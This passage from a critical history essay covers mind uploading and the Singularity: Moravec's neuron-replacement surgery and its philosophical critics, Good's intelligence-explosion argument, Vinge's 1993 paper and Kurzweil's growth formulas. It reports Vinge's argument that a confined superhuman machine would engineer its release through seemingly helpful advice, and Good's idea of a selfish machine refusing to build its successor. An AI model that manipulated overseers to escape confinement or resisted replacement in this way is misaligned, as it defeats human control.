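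If Penrose is right, the operation fails at the beginning, because no program can reproduce what the clump does. The patient or the surgeon might discover this by checking the signals, although Penrose thought the effect of losing a small piece of cortex could be too subtle for the patient to notice. His evidence was indirect. Mathematicians have described exactly defined procedures that no computer can carry out, and he argued that the laws of physics might include something similar. Even if they do, neurons might not use it.

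If Searle is right, Moravec's button test can show that the program works, but not that the patient is still conscious. The program sends the patient's speech areas exactly the signals that the neurons would have sent, so the patient reports no difference even if some experience has disappeared.

Searle discussed a similar replacement, with silicon chips, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He allowed that the patient's experience might continue as before. But he also described a patient who is going blind as the chips go in, tries to tell the doctors, and hears his own voice say that he can see a red object. Searle held that consciousness is a biological product of the brain, and that simulating a brain doesn't produce it, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

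Searle's example has a difficulty. All the patient's remaining neurons receive their usual signals, so they behave exactly as they would in someone who could see. But if the horrified thought "I am going blind" takes place in the brain, some of those neurons would have to behave differently.

The philosopher David Chalmers developed this kind of reply in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) He began by supposing that Searle was right and that a silicon duplicate of a person would feel nothing. If someone then replaced the person's neurons with silicon one at a time, experience would have to disappear somewhere along the way. If it vanished all at once, a single neuron could switch an entire field of experience on and off, which would be unlike any known basic law of nature.

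Otherwise consciousness must fade. Chalmers describes a halfway case named Joe, who is at a basketball game. Joe says the uniforms are bright red and yellow, but he experiences only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains about the noise but experiences it as a distant rumble. He is rational, awake and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers thought this very implausible, because conscious beings in normal circumstances can usually judge their own experience correctly.

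His other thought experiment uses almost the same equipment as Moravec's relays and button. Suppose a silicon circuit sits beside the part of the brain it duplicates, with a switch between them. If the circuit produced different experiences, say blue where the neurons produced red, then flipping the switch would make the patient's experience jump back and forth. The patient could watch closely for the change and still notice nothing. Chalmers found this even harder to believe than the case of Joe.

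He did not claim to have proved his conclusion that experience depends on how a system's parts affect one another and not on what they are made of. His appeal to normal circumstances is also open to challenge, because every conscious being we know of has a brain made of neurons, and it is unclear how much we can infer from their reliability about a brain that is half silicon. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, considers the argument the strongest one for the view that the material is unimportant, but argues that a sceptic can escape it by holding that consciousness has vague boundaries and depends on brain activity as a whole.

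Another writer in The New York Review of Books, discussing Penrose's work, argued more simply that heredity once looked as mysterious as consciousness but turned out to depend on how atoms are arranged. The writer reasoned that consciousness presumably does too, so a machine organised like a brain would probably be conscious. This is a reasonable guess, but biologists could test the explanation of heredity by experiment, and nobody has an equivalent experiment for consciousness.

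### McGinn's review of *Robot*

The philosopher Colin McGinn reviewed Moravec's second book for the *New York Times* in January 1999, together with books by Ray Kurzweil and Neil Gershenfeld. According to Tech Monitor, he criticised all three for relying too much on the Turing test, which he regarded as a form of behaviourism, the doctrine that having a mind consists only of behaving in certain ways.

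The charge does not fit the surgery very well, since the surgeon reproduces the inner workings of the brain as well as the patient's behaviour. But it fits another method Moravec imagined in the 1986 essay, in which a person wears a portable computer for years, like a pair of glasses, while it learns to predict everything they say and do. Eventually it can fool the wearer's friends on the telephone, and when the wearer dies it takes over in a mechanical body, without anyone having measured a neuron. Penrose had objected to the same idea as presented in *Mind Children*. It is much harder to defend than the surgery, because a good impersonator also predicts what someone will say without becoming that person.

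McGinn also thought that Searle's best-known argument, the Chinese Room, was devastating. In this thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for answering Chinese messages so well that people outside think a Chinese speaker is replying. The person understands none of the conversation, and Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*, replied that a human would need perhaps 50,000 years and billions of scratch notes to produce one second of intelligent conversation this way. He argued that the person would be a cog in a vast paper machine, and the understanding would be in the changing pattern of symbols on the paper.

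The numbers involved are too large for anyone to picture Searle's room at the right scale, so our intuitions about it are unreliable. That doesn't prove that the paper in the room understands anything. Moravec thought it obvious that it does, because computer scientists find meaning in patterns every day. Searle would answer that they find meaning in the patterns because people have agreed on what the patterns stand for.

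### Whether a pattern needs a body

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles criticised Moravec for treating a person as information. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), she traced the idea to the 1940s, when engineers defined information mathematically, without regard to its meaning or physical medium. This made it easy for later writers to imagine information moving from one material to another unchanged. Hayles argued that information always exists in some physical form, and that the form affects what it is.

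Moravec could accept that information needs a physical form, since his patient's program always runs on a computer. He has more trouble with the claim that the form matters. A human mind develops in a body that gets hungry and tired, and much of the brain's activity regulates that body. Moravec spends only a few words on replacing the whole body, which he compares to fitting artificial parts in a patient who keeps most of their original body. A program that reproduced every neuron but received none of the body's usual signals might not behave like the same person for long.

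At the end of the 1986 essay, Moravec asked whether a mind needs hardware at all. Programmers can rewrite a program so thoroughly that no part of it matches the original, although both versions calculate the same thing. He argued that a person would survive such a rewrite, and that the soul is therefore in the mathematics. He then wondered whether a complete description of a person in a book might already imply that person's future, and whether that future would feel the same to the person as being alive. He did not think this was sophistry, but he declined to take it further.

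The philosopher Hilary Putnam had rejected the whole approach because of a similar consequence. If a mind exists wherever somebody can interpret a physical process as the right pattern, an ingenious enough interpreter could find one in the moving particles of a rock. In his 1999 letter, Moravec called this a more interesting objection than McGinn's and explored its implications.

This was probably a mistake, because it leaves the patient with no reason to have the operation. If a rock already contains the patient's pattern under some interpretation, the patient has already survived in every rock. Chalmers avoids this problem by requiring that a system have real components whose states depend on one another, and on outside inputs, as the original's do. A working program meets that condition, because changing one part changes what the others do next. A description in a book does not, and neither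 does a rock with a clever interpreter. But anyone who, like Moravec, places the soul in the mathematics alone cannot use this condition.

### Whether small changes add up

Step 4 of the argument has a familiar weakness, which is that many small changes can add up to a large one. Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but removing all of them does not. Penrose had this kind of worry about the surgery. He suggested that as the surgeon removed more of the brain, less of the patient would remain to notice the loss, so awareness could disappear without anyone reporting it.

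Conscious Entities' *Downloading Hauskeller* gives a simpler example. Somebody replaces a picture of the writer, one line of pixels at a time, with a picture of his identical twin. Nobody can see when the picture stops being of the writer, but by the end it is of the twin. The example shows that changes too small to notice can still turn one thing into another. But the final picture is of the twin because its pixels came from a picture of him, whereas the simulated clumps come from the patient's own brain.

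Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, defends the gradual method with a thought experiment about a man called Dave. Surgeons replace one per cent of his brain each month with a circuit that does the same job, and after a hundred months no biological brain is left. Chalmers assumes, from his earlier work, that Dave's consciousness continues unchanged. If so, it is very hard to believe that Dave dies in any particular month, and if he never dies, he is still there at the end. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, and he considers it the safest method.

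It is not clear that the slow schedule should matter, though it makes the argument sound better. If Dave survives a hundred months of surgery, he presumably survives a hundred days, and it is hard to see why a hundred seconds would kill him. At some point the operation is so fast that it amounts to destroying the brain and starting a copy. One can conclude, as Moravec did, that copying is also survival, or conclude that the slow version was never as safe as it looked.

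### Two survivors

Copying has a problem that gradual replacement avoids. Suppose a matter transmitter sends one traveller to two receivers. If the people who step out in Paris and Tokyo are both the traveller, then they are the same person, even though one may be asleep while the other is having lunch.

Moravec accepted that one person would be in two places, though only for an instant. As soon as the copies have different experiences, they begin to become different people. Destroying either copy immediately after arrival loses nothing, because the other can still do everything that person might have done, but destroying one after a year is murder. He admitted that nobody could say exactly when one person becomes two, and compared this question to that of when a fetus becomes a person.

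This position is consistent, but few people could act on it. Someone who had just walked out of the receiver in Paris would not agree to die just because a person in Tokyo had the same memories. Moravec explained this reluctance as an instinct left over from a time when everyone had only one copy, and compared it to fear of flying. But a nervous passenger can look up the accident rate, while no such record exists for copied people, and a copy would say that everything had gone well whether or not the original person had survived.

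In the 1978 version of the surgery, the instruments do not damage the clumps, so a surgeon could measure and simulate every clump without installing the relays or removing anything. A complete program would then be running beside a healthy person on the operating table, and almost everyone would say that person was the patient. Chalmers calls a procedure that leaves the original intact nondestructive uploading, and he uses it to state the pessimist's case. If the program is not the patient while the patient is alive, it is difficult to see how removing the brain would turn it into the patient.

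Weber argues in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that gradual replacement differs from copying in what causes the resulting mind's states. In gradual replacement, each new part takes over a job inside a working brain, so the patient's later states develop from the patient's own earlier ones, whereas a separate copy gets its states from a scan. Ordinary objects often survive gradual replacement, as a ship does when its owner replaces the planks over many years.

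If Weber is right, the patient may survive the operation, but Moravec would not get most of what he wanted from it. Backups and radio travel involve copying, which the argument from gradual replacement does not cover. They preserve the person only if pattern identity is true in its full form, meaning that any faithful copy of a person is that person.

### What the operation takes for granted

The argument also assumes that the simulated clump already works. Moravec names instruments, including neutron tomography and "phased array radio encephalography", and says that the surgeon derives all the relevant parameters, but he does not say what they are. They would presumably include the strength of every connection and how each one changes as the patient learns, because a program that matched the clump for a few seconds of testing could still go wrong the next day. In the *After Life* version,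 the surgeon has "a comprehensive understanding of human neural architecture", which is a large part of what would have to be discovered first.

Filiss, a critic of uploading, makes the same complaint in *Pattern Identity*. He considered Moravec's defence of uploading the most complete in print, but found no evidence in it that anyone could carry out an upload. Later admirers tended to improve the surgeon rather than address this problem. *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, a page for general readers, gives the surgeon billions of nanometre-scale fingers that peel away cells and close blood vessels as they go, but doesn't explain how anyone would build such a hand.

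No existing instrument can measure a living human brain in nearly this much detail. Later researchers who worked on scanning mostly planned to slice and image preserved brains, which is closer to Martin's proposal than to Moravec's.

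## From Good's ultraintelligent machine to Vinge's Singularity

Moravec offered his operation as a way for people to keep up with machines that continually improved themselves. Others had predicted such machines before him. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI, traces the prediction back to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and would probably take control at some stage. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German ciphers during the war, turned this expectation into an argument. About twenty years later, the novelist Vernor Vinge called the expected event the Singularity, the name most people now use for it.

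### Good's argument

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wrote that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution had taken billions of years to produce animals and only about a million to produce people. He thought a much more expensive machine of the same kind would match a human baby, and that a little more money would produce a baby Newton. Its makers could educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Science would then advance far faster than it ever had. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

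The version that later writers quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It leaves out the lizard and begins with a definition. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
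3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

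The argument depends on step 2. Without it, an ultraintelligent machine would be useful in medicine or physics, but there would be no reason to expect a more intelligent one to follow. A machine that is better at designing intelligent machines speeds up the next round of design, whereas a better aeroplane does not make its engineers better at designing aeroplanes.

Step 4 does not follow from the earlier steps, so Good's paragraph is not the "simple and elegant proof" that Gizmodo calls it. Suppose each generation of machines designs twice as fast as the one before, and the first redesign takes two years. If every redesign is equally difficult, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, and the whole endless series takes four years. But if every redesign is three times as difficult as the last, each takes longer even though the machines are getting cleverer, and the tenth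 takes about seventy-seven years. Step 2 is true in both cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, has every reason to want the argument to work, but his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats Good's paragraph as a question about growth rates and calls the subject an open problem.

Good had similar doubts in 1962. He accepted that machines might reach a ceiling and remain merely very useful for looking things up, translating and writing uninspired poetry, though he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. In a note he considered whether a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, as a business or a country can. He also wondered whether a selfish machine would refuse to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. An editor added that some scientific problems, such as psychical research,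 might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a long time over them. The example is dated, but the point is sound, since a machine that designs a new chip in a minute still has to wait for a factory to make it.

Good paid less attention to the condition at the end of step 5 than later writers would. The blog flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces the paragraph and the sentences after it, where he remarked that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, and that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. But his paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, because he thought doing without the machine was a greater risk than building it.

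Most of the paper is about how a brain might store meaning, because Good thought designers would have to understand human thought better before they could build such a machine. He expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. About the machines that would follow, he asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

### Moravec's version

Moravec described the same loop in his 1978 essay, without citing Good. Machines as clever as people could work as programmers and engineers, improving their own hardware and software. Each generation would be smarter and cheaper than the last, and he saw no reason to treat human intelligence as an upper limit.

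Moravec's premise is easier to accept than Good's. Good's loop starts with a machine that surpasses everyone at everything, whereas Moravec's needs only a machine about as good as an ordinary engineer, because it would cost less than a person, could specialise in one task and would work without tiring. His loop starts even earlier than that, because he expected the first crude programs on faster computers to be "inefficient kludges" (clumsy makeshifts) "busily contributing to their own improvement".

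For the same reason, Moravec's version has no intelligence explosion. He expected machines to think as well as people in about ten years, and that ability to cost as little as a pocket calculator fifteen years later. His forecast also didn't depend on the machines being docile. He wrote that they would outclass people however benevolent they were.

### The 1983 column

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He said in a 2001 interview with the trade magazine *Locus*, cited in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a column of about 900 words in *Omni*, a glossy monthly that mixed science journalism with fiction. The column is the earliest use of the word in this sense that the dictionary's contributors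 have found.

Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the space-time at the centre of a black hole. Physicists call that centre a singularity because their equations stop giving usable answers there. As evidence, Vinge, a science fiction writer, complained that nobody could now write a realistic story about an interstellar future. He said that to set a story more than a century ahead, a writer needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

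Vinge's difficulty with plotting his fiction led him to a claim about the limits of prediction. Other writers soon began using the word loosely. In a 1989 story in the science fiction magazine *Analog*, Marc Stiegler had a character explain the Singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. The character credits the idea to "Vernor and Vinge". Stiegler's version also left out the superhuman minds that Vinge considered essential.

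The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word "singularity" in the 1950s much as Stiegler's character does. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Vinge quoted this in 1993 and credited von Neumann with the word, but thought von Neumann was still talking about ordinary progress.

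### The 1993 paper

The full statement of the idea came ten years after the column, in a talk that opened with a forecast. "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence," wrote Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, adding that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four ways in which this might happen:

- Engineers might develop computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
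- A large computer network, together with its users, might wake up as a superhuman entity.
- People and computers might become so closely linked that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Uploading does not appear among them, although Vinge had read Moravec's *Mind Children*. He wrote that his forecast rested largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he cited the book for that improvement. This is good evidence by the standard of influence set out earlier, because the citation is attached to the claim that depends on it. After a friend reminded him that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for the last thirty years, Vinge made his forecast more specific, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He didn't explain how he chose these years,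 but they are close to 2010 and 2030, Moravec's two dates for hardware to match the brain.

Vinge's debt to Good is harder to judge. He quoted the 1965 argument at length, and he clearly remembered hearing in the 1960s about another of Good's ideas, a "Meta-Golden Rule" that we should treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us. But he told *Locus* that he had looked for precursors when he wrote the 1993 essay, and he may have found the 1965 argument then or already known it.

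Most of the essay's practical suggestions are about linking people and computers, which Vinge called Intelligence Amplification. He thought this was probably an easier route than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed chess tournaments for mixed teams of people and programs, and software that would let a group of colleagues work as a single organism. He had hoped to find Intelligence Amplification safer than AI, but admitted that he had not. Enhanced individuals might form a sinister elite, and a creature built from scratch might turn out kinder than one whose instincts evolved for fighting.

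Vinge's sharpest disagreement with Good was over control. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed keeping such machines under physical confinement or strict rules. Vinge argued that confinement would fail, and asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. One minute for the masters would be nearly two years for the prisoner, which is ample time to devise helpful advice that would also lead to the prisoner's release. He also thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and that competition would favour whoever left them out.

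The prisoner in this argument is superhuman only in speed, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. He doubted that speed alone would make a mind very different in kind, since a dog's mind running for a thousand years would probably not produce a single human insight. His claim about prediction depends on strong superhumanity, meaning a mind that is better and not just faster.

### Whether prediction breaks down

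Vinge thought that at the Singularity "our models must be discarded". Two years later he told *Wired*, in an interview excerpted by Elon University, that things would be completely unknowable beyond that point. The reasoning is that predicting what a much cleverer mind would do requires being about as clever. This is plausible for particular ideas, and Good had already declined to guess the design principles of later machines.

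Vinge's claim that human models fail at the Singularity is much less plausible for outcomes than for particular actions. A weak chess player cannot predict a champion's next move but can safely predict the result. In the same essay, Vinge predicted that entities after the Singularity would communicate at very high speed, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit a problem. He also expected competition to drive the whole process. Some models evidently still apply, and he uses one of them to argue for worrying about control.

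One contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a collection of replies on the economist Robin Hanson's website, argued that nothing works perfectly, so glitches and power failures would interrupt any group that tried to pull away from the rest of humanity. Commanding physical power would also still mean dealing with everyone else. The contributor was thinking about enhanced people, but the objection also applies to machines and to step 4 of Good's argument, where design continues with no mention of supplies.

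Good and Vinge therefore made separate claims, and one could be right without the other. A series of increasingly intelligent machines would be an intelligence explosion, but the future could remain predictable if the machines were docile and explained themselves clearly. A single superhuman mind might make the future unpredictable even if it never designed another. Later writers often treated the two claims as one. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes Good's explosion and then notes that later authors have called it the Singularity, citing Vinge and Ray Kurzweil.

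### What the NASA symposium did

Vinge gave his talk on 30 or 31 March 1993 at Vision-21, a symposium in Westlake, Ohio, sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. According to NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), its purpose was to stimulate thinking across the sciences needed to explore and develop space over the next thousand years. Four months earlier, Schilling's *Announcement and CFP* (1992) had advertised it on Usenet, the discussion network of the early internet, under the subtitle "Interdisciplinary Science and Engineering in the Era of Cyberspace".

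The other keynote speakers were Carol Stoker, Myron Krueger and Hans Moravec. Moravec's paper, "The Universal Robot" (N94-27361), begins on page 35 of NASA Conference Publication 10129, the same volume that contains Vinge's. Moravec had dated the text July 1991, and the Ars Electronica festival in Austria had already published it that year.

Moravec and Vinge disagreed about when machines would match human intelligence and how quickly the change would happen. Moravec's *The Universal Robot* predicted robots with roughly the brainpower of a reptile between 2000 and 2010. In the following decade, robots would learn from signals that stood in for pain and pleasure, and in the 2020s they would rehearse tasks in a simulated world before attempting them. They would reason like people between 2030 and 2040, after the latest date Vinge expected for the Singularity. Vinge used Moravec's own curve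 for hardware progress, but imagined an event that might take "the blink of an eye".

Vinge's *Omni* column had been an opinion piece by a science fiction writer, but his 1993 symposium paper had a government imprint. It carried a NASA report number, and NASA's *Vision-21* (1993) went out on microfiche to the depository libraries, which hold federal publications for the public. Publishing the paper did not mean that NASA endorsed its forecast, but people who repeated the claim could now cite NASA and the symposium.

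*Whole Earth Review*, a Californian magazine, then printed a slightly changed version of the paper in its Winter 1993 issue. One copy of that version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), has an introduction signed by Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*. Vinge also allowed anyone to reproduce the complete article in any medium, which made it easy to post on the early web. Moravec's pages at Carnegie Mellon hosted a copy, and so did the website of Kurzweil, who later predicted his own date for the Singularity. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge mentions that he had heard of translations into Belarusian and Punjabi.

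By the spring of 1994 the idea was common enough among science fiction readers that a writer in *Science Fiction Eye* made fun of it. He or she described an illness whose sufferers talked excitedly about the Singularity and thought it pointless to work in doomed industries such as microelectronics. Vinge had already been publishing for those readers for almost thirty years, so the joke does not show how much NASA's imprint helped spread the idea.

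### The dates and the feedback claim

Good first guessed 1978 for an ultraintelligent machine, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one before the end of the century. Both dates passed without such a machine. Vinge's headline forecast of thirty years ran out in March 2023, and no machine had surpassed people overall by then. As of October 2026, his more careful range has a little over four years left.

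Vinge's prediction has stayed open partly because he built in a delay. He expected the software to involve many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. By the early 2000s the largest supercomputers had passed the ten trillion operations a second that *Mind Children* gave for the brain, but none had become self-aware.

Vinge also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. At an August 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines, a supercomputer company, most participants had agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought single neurons might compute far more than people supposed, in which case the computers of the day could be as much as ten billion times too weak. At one doubling every eighteen months, closing that gap would take about fifty years, until 2042.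 Vinge's greater fear was that engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Hardware improvement would then level off in the early 2000s, leaving people with very powerful computers but no runaway growth in machine intelligence. Individual processor speeds did level off in the middle of that decade, but manufacturers used more processors at once, and total computing power kept growing. Vinge still took the possibility of failure seriously in 2007, when he gave a talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

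Recent AI bears most directly on Good's second step. Designing an AI system consists largely of writing and testing programs, and language models can now program well. A developer can therefore use a model to work on its successor's software, as Moravec proposed in 1978. This does not require a machine that already surpasses everyone at everything, so on this point Moravec's version has turned out to be a better guide than Good's.

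A company can count how much of its code a model wrote to learn how much of the work machines have taken over, but that count doesn't establish whether the loop is speeding up. If models did nine-tenths of the work on their successors instantly, while people did the remaining tenth at their usual pace, the whole job would go only ten times faster, however capable the models became, until they took over some of that last tenth. To learn whether an explosion has begun, the company would have to measure how long each generation takes to produce the next and how much better the result is, then separate the models' contribution from that of the computers and staff it added in the meantime. The last step is the difficult one because AI companies have been increasing all of these at once.

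## The popular books that carried both ideas to general readers

Vinge's 1993 paper reached science fiction readers, space researchers and people on the early web. The general public learned about superintelligence and mind uploading from books, which shops sold beside other popular science. A book also "gets around the need for full peer review", as Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who spent most of his career at MIT, wrote on his website while working on a technical book of his own.

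Peer review can reject good work, as Brooks knew. Two reviewers recommended against publishing one of his early papers on robot control, but the editor published it anyway, and it became one of the best known in robotics. Still, a peer reviewer would probably have asked Moravec to separate his estimate of the brain's computing power from his claims about surviving as a program. Penrose made that kind of complaint in a review that appeared after the book was published.

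### Drexler, Moravec and Regis

In 1981, Eric Drexler argued in the journal *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that chemists who learned to design proteins could use them to build molecular machines. He discussed the consequences in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), which had a foreword by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Drexler described "assemblers", molecular machines that would put molecules together in any stable arrangement, including copies of themselves. If one assembler copied itself in a thousand seconds, and every copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion after ten hours.

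Drexler thought assemblers could also repair cells, which gave him a mechanism for reviving frozen bodies, something Ettinger had left to the medicine of a later century. He also thought they could build a machine that worked like a brain but ran about a million times faster. None of this had been in the journal article, and chemists objected to the assembler itself. In 2001 the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued in *Scientific American* that an assembler would need several tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, that the fingers would not fit, and that atoms would stick to them. *The End of the World*, a computer science professor's reading list for students, included Smalley's article along with works by Vinge and Kurzweil.

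Harvard University Press published Moravec's *Mind Children* in October 1988. German, Spanish, Japanese, French and Portuguese editions followed between 1990 and 1992, and there was also an Italian edition. The translated titles suggest how each publisher saw the book. The German subtitle means "the race between human and artificial intelligence", and the French title, *Une vie après la vie*, means "a life after life".

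The promotional description of *Mind Children* compares reading it to hearing Orville Wright lecture on the future of transport, and calls Moravec a "serious scholar". It predicts that within forty years machines will match people at reasoning, perceiving and acting, because computers will by then reach ten trillion calculations a second. This treats a forecast about hardware as a forecast about ability, though Moravec himself sometimes kept the two apart. In his 1998 paper he expected cheap machines that could run 100 trillion instructions a second in the 2020s, but in *Rise of the Robots*, which *Scientific American* reprinted in 2008, he predicted that robots with that much power would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

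In *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* (1990), the science writer Ed Regis brought together the people behind cryonics, space colonies, Drexler's assemblers and Moravec's imagined surgery for uploading a mind. The title refers to chickens that physiologists had raised in a centrifuge. Regis was amused by his subjects and fond of them, and he added no technical argument. But readers interested in cryonics also learned about uploading, and that the same people tended to believe in both.

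### Ray Kurzweil's books

Ray Kurzweil was already a successful inventor of reading machines for blind people, music synthesizers and speech recognition software when he wrote his first book on the subject, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990). He followed it with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), *How to Create a Mind* (2012) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

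Kurzweil's claims grew more definite over the first three books. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, an essay that led up to the 2005 book, Kurzweil (2001) recalled that he had ended his first book with machines more intelligent than people and had found it hard to see any further. After twenty years of thinking about it, he believed he could. He therefore kept Vinge's word "Singularity" but dropped Vinge's main point, that nobody could see past the event. For Kurzweil, the Singularity was the stretch of an exponential curve where growth looks almost vertical, and people would stay on the curve by merging with their machines. He predicted that by about 2030 billions of robots the size of blood cells would scan the brain from inside its capillaries, and that engineers could then re-create a particular person's brain in a computer.

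In 2001 Kurzweil was more doubtful than Moravec had ever been in print that a person would survive uploading. He wrote that if his brain were successfully scanned while he slept and the old one were no longer needed, he would wish the new Ray well but conclude that this new Ray was somebody else. He suspected that gradually replacing the brain was no safer than copying it, but left the question open. By 2005 he was advising readers to think of themselves as an evolving pattern.

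### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law starts from the observation that people use each generation of tools to make the next. Better computers help engineers design better computers, so improvements come faster. He thought biological evolution sped up in the same way, with DNA making later evolutionary experiments quicker, and he treated technology as a continuation of evolution.

The mathematical version is in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. It uses V for the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t for time; c₁ to c₄ are constants.

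1. Computing speed is proportional to knowledge: V = c₁W.
2. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing speed: dW/dt = c₂V.
3. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W.
4. Something that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially: W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the knowledge at the start.

This gives a constant doubling time, like Moore's law. But Kurzweil's data showed the doubling time shrinking, from three years in the early twentieth century to two in the middle and one by the end. To explain this he added the money that the world spends on computing, N, which also grows exponentially:

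5. N = c₃e^(c₄t).
6. Knowledge now grows in proportion to both spending and speed: dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W.
7. The solution is W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)], an exponential inside an exponential.

The algebra is right, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on step 2. If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the square root of computing speed, because the easy discoveries come first, and each quantity starts at 1, then knowledge grows 36-fold in ten units of time, compared with 22,000-fold in Kurzweil's version. If the rate is instead proportional to the square of the speed, knowledge becomes infinite after one unit of time. Kurzweil rejected that last possibility because finite matter and energy could hardly hold infinite knowledge. He called his own assumption conservative, arguing that inventions multiply one another's effects.

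There is some evidence that discoveries do get harder. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that doubling the density of a computer chip took more than eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. In Kurzweil's model, rising spending should have made the doublings come faster, but for chip density it only sustained them.

### From the formula to a date

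In his 2001 essay Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 calculators and computers. If S is the number of calculations a second that $1,000 buys in year Y, then

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2023, (Y − 1900)/100 is 1.23, and 3.4 to the power of 1.23 is about 4.505. Multiplying by 6 gives 27.03, and subtracting 11 gives 16.03. So on the curve, $1,000 buys about 10^16 calculations a second in 2023, the appendix's estimate for a human brain. The same formula gives the other values here.

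| Year | Calculations a second for $1,000 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 8 months |

Kurzweil thought that simulating every neuron and connection in detail, as uploading would require, might take 10^19 calculations a second. That is a thousand times the earlier figure, but the curve is so steep that the formula reaches it in about 2032, only nine years later.

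He reached his best-known date, 2045, by also estimating how much the world would spend on computing. He expected $1,000 to buy about 10^26 calculations a second in the mid-2040s, his estimate for all human brains combined. The world would by then be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000, so one year's new machines would have a billion times the power of all human brains. He called that the Singularity. The appendix puts the $1,000 milestone at 2049, a few years later.

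Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, 2045, is the year in which he expects computers to pass a threshold that he picked. If he had picked a million instead of a billion, the date would be about seven years earlier. His curve has no special point in 2045, because an exponential has no corner, and the point where it seems to turn upward depends on the scale of the graph. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical chapter on Kurzweil's forecasts, explains that a mathematical singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity. Kurzweil admitted that his function never reaches infinity.

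Consumer hardware fell short of Kurzweil's 2023 milestone. A top consumer graphics card of 2022 did about 80 trillion ordinary calculations a second and cost roughly $2,000, which makes 40 trillion for $1,000. Kurzweil's curve requires about 250 times more. He wrote in 2001 that his figures from 2000 onwards assumed a simpler kind of calculation, the kind neural networks use, which he thought was at least a hundred times cheaper. The card has special circuits for these calculations, but they close only part of the gap. In ordinary calculations, the hardware had reached the curve's value for 2015. It had comfortably passed the ten trillion that Moravec forecast for 2030, because Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was a thousand times lower than Kurzweil's.

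### Objections and Kurzweil's replies

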